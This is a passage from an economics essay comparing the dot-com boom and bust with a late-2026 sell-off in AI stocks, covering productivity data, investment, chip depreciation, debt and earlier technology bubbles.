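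Jorgenson and colleagues did not expect this. In February 2007 they projected growth of 2.5% a year for the next decade and saw little evidence that the country would return to the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s. Ten years of growth at 2.5% raise output per hour by 28%, while ten years at 1.5% raise it by 16%, so the faster path ends about 10% higher. They had also published a pessimistic projection of 1.36%, which was very close to Murray's figure for a slightly narrower part of the economy. Other forecasters were also too optimistic. The ten-year projections that Oliner and colleagues collected that year ranged from 2.0% to 2.5%, and the lowest came from Gordon, who had long been sceptical about computers.

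Fernald argues that productivity growth slowed because the easy gains from IT had run out. A retailer can reorganise its supply chain around fast information only once, and its later improvements are smaller. He shows that the slowdown was greatest in the industries that made IT or used it heavily. Productivity growth in wholesale trade, which computers had changed a great deal, slowed in all 50 states and Washington, D.C. The housing and finance boom of the 2000s explains little of the slowdown, because the rest of the economy slowed even more.

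This limits the weaker version of the optimist case. Nine years of faster growth permanently raised Americans' output per hour, but the faster growth itself did not last. Productivity grew slowly between 2004 and 2010, even though the share of American adults with broadband rose from about a quarter to two-thirds.

Official output leaves out much of what the internet provides, such as free maps, video and search, but the missing value seems too small to explain the slowdown. Fernald cites an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee that free internet services are worth about $300 billion a year to US consumers, or 2% of GDP. Even if all of that value had appeared within a single decade, it would have added only 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, and the slowdown was nearly ten times as large. Older statistics missed improvements too, so counting what both periods missed may explain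 even less of the slowdown.

### How the figures misled people at the time

Few people could see either the start or the end of the surge as it happened. In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour had grown by 0.8% in 1996. A year later it had raised the figure to 1.9%, mainly because a new survey showed that people had worked fewer hours than it had assumed. By 2007 the estimate for 1996 was 2.7%. Anyone who relied on the first estimate would have concluded that computers were still doing little for the economy, even though productivity was growing faster than its average over the previous two decades.

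Forecasters first underestimated productivity growth, then overestimated it. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office projected growth of about 1.2% a year for the next decade. By January 2001, two months before the recession began, it had raised its projection to 2.7%.

Early estimates of productivity growth after the crash were too high. The first official figures for 2000–03 showed growth of 3.8% a year, which revisions soon cut to 3.4%. Slower growth in later years had lowered the average since 2000 to 2.8% by March 2007. That still looked healthy enough to support projections of continued fast growth, although the slowdown had begun about three years earlier.

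### Who gained

Average output per hour does not show who received the extra income. *The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012) used a commercial database of more than 300,000 workplaces to compare businesses' investment in advanced internet technology with wage growth in US counties from 1995 to 2000. Investment was associated with substantial wage growth only in the 6% of counties that already had large, wealthy and well-educated populations and many firms that used IT heavily. There was no apparent link elsewhere, even though the technology had spread widely. The study ends in 2000, so other counties may have benefited later.

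Hombert and Matray's *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* uses French records that link employees to their employers. It compares skilled people who started work in information and communication technology during the late-1990s boom with similar people who started in other industries. The technology workers earned about 5% more at first, but 6% less fifteen years later.

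In a later version of the study, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026), Hombert and Matray conclude that the workers lost earnings because their skills went out of date unusually fast. They reject two other explanations, that the bust was to blame and that the boom had drawn in weaker workers. They also find that investors had given disproportionate amounts of money to the firms whose workers later lost the most productivity. The study covers one country, and it cannot show whether the things these people built were worth more to others than the earnings they lost. But it is evidence against the claim that the boom's lessons outlived its companies, because many of the skills that investors paid people to learn soon lost their value.

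## Whether the precedent holds for AI

AI shares have so far fallen much less than internet shares did after 2000. The Nasdaq Composite fell 10% in a week, from 25,136.27 on 13 November 2026 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close mixed*, 2026) to 22,617.73 (Troise and Veiga, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, Associated Press, 2026). Half of that fall came on the last day. The index had regained most of the loss by 1 December, but it fell 2.4% on 4 December, to 24,186.78 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

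Accounts of the Nasdaq's November loss differ mainly because they cover different periods. The Bull's *Nasdaq Composite Finds Some Relief Into December* (2026) puts the fall over the calendar month at 3.8%, and the fall from October's record to the low of 20 November at 18.5%. On those figures, the index ended 4 December about 13% below its record. The partial rebound is a poor guide to what comes next, because the Nasdaq also rebounded in 2000. It lost 25% in one week of April, rose by more than a quarter by the start of September, and then fell for another two years.

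Some of the selling had little to do with whether AI works. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was in turmoil over a scandal involving its chief executive, interest rates were rising, and voters had just elected candidates who want to slow the building of data centres. The news on 4 December was more relevant. OpenAI had ended November with revenue of about $50 billion a year, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes the deeper worry as whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment. The optimist argument depends on treating profit and productivity separately.

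*The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026), which Newsweek published three days after the low, applies that argument to the November fall. Croucher makes the weaker version of it, suggesting that investors were judging how companies pay for AI rather than the technology, which can thrive even if many of its funders falter. Croucher also thinks that a moderate fall would help, because companies would build more selectively and households would be less angry about electricity prices. This is almost the reverse of the stronger version, because Croucher wants investors to be careful again, while Bezos and Thompson value a bubble because it pays for things that careful investors would refuse.

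After the 2000 crash, investors stopped funding sound internet ventures along with silly ones, which gives little reason to expect a crash to improve their judgement. Croucher accepts that a long crash could deprive promising AI start-ups of funding too.

### What AI has added to the economy so far

AI's abilities are no longer much in doubt, so the debate has moved to their economic effect. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to run the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the US economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), he concludes that the economy would not be very different without the AI boom.

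Furman measured how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed three-quarters of it went on imports, which do not add to US output, so the building boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The stock market boom also made shareholders feel richer and spend more, which brings the total to about 0.6%.

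These figures measure the effect of building AI and owning shares in it, not of using it. Furman's simulation leaves out productivity gains, so it would produce much the same result if the equipment were never switched on. He believes these gains are beginning, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

US productivity growth had sped up about five years before the Nasdaq peaked in 2000, so optimists after that crash could cite gains that had already happened. After an AI crash now, they would be relying mostly on gains still to come. Their best reply is that official figures missed the start of the last surge until statisticians revised them. Output figures are still being revised. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reports that the economy grew much faster in the third quarter than officials had first estimated. Firms may also be reorganising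 their work around AI, with gains that will only show up later. AI could therefore be producing real gains that the figures don't yet show, but there may also be little to find.

Many economists are doubtful about AI shares but hopeful about the technology. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, told Paul Krugman in a conversation published by Krugman as *bubbel trubbel* (2026) that AI was "probably a bubble". Bernstein also expected AI to raise productivity significantly and perhaps transform it.

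Furman's data also partly support Baker's complaint that bubbles misdirect money. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction spending fell by 22% for factories and by 13% each for offices and warehouses. AI may not have caused all of this. But the boom arrived when the economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates, which discourages other construction.

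### What an AI bust would leave behind

Most of the cost of a fibre route was in the long-lasting trench, whereas most AI-boom spending goes on computers. Furman assumes that imports supply close to 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction, and 75% of the spending overall. These figures imply that construction makes up less than a fifth of the spending.

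Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts, close to Thompson's estimate for AI chips. A chip that old still works, but a newer one does the same job with less electricity, so the old one may not be worth running. An AI chip left idle for five years would have lost most of its value, whereas dark fibre could sit unused for years until customers needed it.

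Optimists answer that the chips last longer than the accounts imply. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use. That is good evidence that old chips stay useful during a shortage, when any working chip is worth running. But in a bust, bankrupt companies would be selling newer chips cheaply, and owners would retire their oldest ones first.

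The buildings and their power supplies would last much longer. A site with a large grid connection is valuable because a new connection can take years to arrange, and other industries could use some of the extra generating capacity. Furman finds that construction spending on power, including oil and gas, rose by 6% over the past year, and thinks some of it is probably for data centres.

Trained models would also survive. A model is a large file of numbers, which does not wear out and costs almost nothing to copy. Some companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and could keep running even if the maker failed. Amazon unveiled one called Ergo on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Creditors would take over a bankrupt company's private models and could sell them, much as they sold fibre. A model still needs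 chips and electricity, though, and the information it contains gradually goes out of date. Engineers would keep their know-how as well, but Hombert and Matray's study of French workers found that skills learned in a technology boom can lose value quickly.

An AI bust would therefore leave more knowledge and less lasting equipment than the telecom bust did, which weakens the stronger version's argument about infrastructure. Furman puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. If four-fifths of that pays for equipment that lasts five or six years, a country that kept spending at this rate would eventually need about 2% of GDP a year just for replacements. The services would have to be worth more than that for the country to gain. A modest improvement in office software would not be worth that much, but a technology on the scale of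 the 1990s computer boom easily would, since making and using IT raised US output per hour by about 7% in a decade.

### Whether AI can advance without new money

Internet use could keep growing after 2001 because subscribers' fees paid for it and much of the fibre was already in the ground. AI companies could probably keep today's models available in the same way, since an existing model only has to earn more than the cost of the chips and electricity it uses. Developing better models is different, because developers have generally used much more computing power for each generation and paid for it largely with investors' money or profits from other businesses. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier. OpenAI, one of the largest users of such chips, takes in less than half as much in a year as Nvidia did in that quarter. The gap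 suggests that spending on equipment has run well ahead of what customers pay for AI, although it does not measure losses, because many other companies also use Nvidia's chips.

However, spending on chips could fall without shrinking the stock of chips in use. Suppose that companies bought $25 billion of chips in one year and doubled their purchases each year until they reached $400 billion in the fifth. If each chip lasts five years, they would then have $775 billion worth in service. If they halved their purchases to $200 billion a year, they would have $1,000 billion worth in service five years later. Spending would have to fall by more than 60%, to below $155 billion a year, for the stock to shrink over that period. These amounts are invented, but the doubling is in line with Nvidia's recent sales. Newer chips also do more work for the same money.

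So AI could keep spreading through a severe slump. Progress at the frontier would probably slow, because the stock in this example grows by less than a third in five years after doubling every year. The internet after 2001 is a reasonable precedent if optimists expect firms to gradually learn to use models about as good as today's. Optimists who expect much more capable models also need investment to continue, or researchers to find ways to make progress without it.

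Optimists have some grounds for expecting one or the other. Richard Saperstein, the chief investment officer of Treasury Partners, argues that slower spending would free up cash at the hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies, and make the cycle last longer. Croucher expects that efficient new models may need less computing power. Some developers have raised money in time, as Amazon did a month before the Nasdaq peaked in 2000. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares at $83 in the largest share offering ever and began trading on 19 November, one day before the worst of the November sell-off. The shares reached $115.10 on the first day, closed at $88.30 on the second, and briefly fell below $83 the following week. Developers that still need to raise money may get worse terms.

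### Profits, debt and interest rates

The companies paying for most of the AI boom are much stronger financially than the dot-coms were. Hyperscalers such as Amazon and Microsoft make large profits from other businesses, and the European Central Bank (ECB) accepts that their earnings have broadly kept pace with expectations. This is the optimists' best reason to expect a milder bust than the dot-com one.

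But profits no longer cover the spending. Croucher reports the ECB's finding that free cash flow, the cash a company has left after running costs and investment, turned negative this year at most US hyperscalers. Croucher also reports that the bank cites forecasts of about $5.5 trillion in capital spending by the largest US technology companies by 2030. These companies are borrowing to fill the gap. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the ECB also counted more than $4 trillion in AI commitments that do not appear on big technology companies' balance sheets.

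The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that circular financing makes the true demand for AI hard to judge. If a chip maker invests in a start-up that spends the money on chips, the chip maker's sales rise without any new customer having paid for AI. Nvidia has invested in its own customers and backed loans for their data centres, and now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about doing so. In the 1990s, equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to telecom carriers, and lost both the loans and the customers when the carriers failed.

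Lenders have begun to worry. Oracle builds data centres and is heavily indebted. The cost of insuring its debt rose in November, and its shares reached their lowest level in more than three years on 4 December.

None of this counts against the weaker version. The ECB warns that the boom could end in overbuilding, wasted capital and losses for creditors even if AI transforms the global economy. Debt matters more to the stronger version, because it determines how much a bust harms people who never bought AI shares. The ECB thinks euro-area banks have little direct exposure to AI, but it fears they could lose money through their links to investment funds and other lenders.

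Estimates of the wider damage are fairly reassuring. Furman's model implies that if the building boom ended and the share gains vanished, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, which is far from a recession. The economist Menzie Chinn reaches a similar view in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). He considers a $3 trillion loss of share wealth and cites an estimate that Americans spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar they lose. That would reduce their spending by about $80 billion, or a quarter of 1% of GDP. Neither calculation includes a wave of defaults, and Chinn warns that a disorderly fall would also reduce demand by making people more uncertain.

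The Federal Reserve may also be slower to help than it was in 2001, when it cut interest rates repeatedly. Inflation is now above its target, and on 4 December traders saw a roughly 95% chance that it would raise rates the following week. The Fed has room to cut rates if a crash comes, but it would have to weigh the slump against inflation.

### Bubbles in other technologies

Even if AI closely resembles the internet, the internet is only one precedent, and people remember it because the technology succeeded. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, who also worked on the study of dot-com pitches, tried to avoid this problem in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019). To find out what set bubbles apart, they examined 88 major technologies from a span of about 150 years, including some that had bubbles, such as aircraft and broadcast radio, and many that became important without one, such as lasers and FM radio.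 Bubbles were more likely when nobody knew how a technology would make money, when it made a good story, when the public could buy shares in companies that specialised in it, and when many inexperienced investors were in the market.

A technology can therefore succeed without a bubble, although a bubble may be a weak sign of importance. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu et al., 2018) found bubbles around 73% of 51 major innovations, with larger bubbles around the more radical ones. But both studies covered only technologies that had turned out to be major, so neither can show how often investors get excited about technologies that disappoint.

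Fuel cells are one such case. Shares in makers such as Ballard and Plug Power soared in early 2000 and then lost most of their value. Twenty-five years later, hardly any cars run on fuel cells. The technology has since found a market in AI, and shares in Bloom Energy rose by 18% on 1 December after reports that SpaceX would use its fuel cells to power a data centre. Even so, someone who invested in 2000 would have waited decades for the promised transformation.

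Optimists can fairly reply that AI already has far more paying customers than fuel cells had in 2000, so the record of failed technologies is less relevant to it. Venture capital offers some evidence for the stronger version of their argument. *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) compared US start-ups that got their first funding in busy and quiet markets between 1985 and 2004. Those funded in busy markets were more likely to fail, but those that went public were worth more and had more patents. This fits the idea that easy money pays for riskier experiments, some of which succeed. It does not show that the successes were worth the cost of the failures, or that the successful start-ups could not have found funding a few years later.
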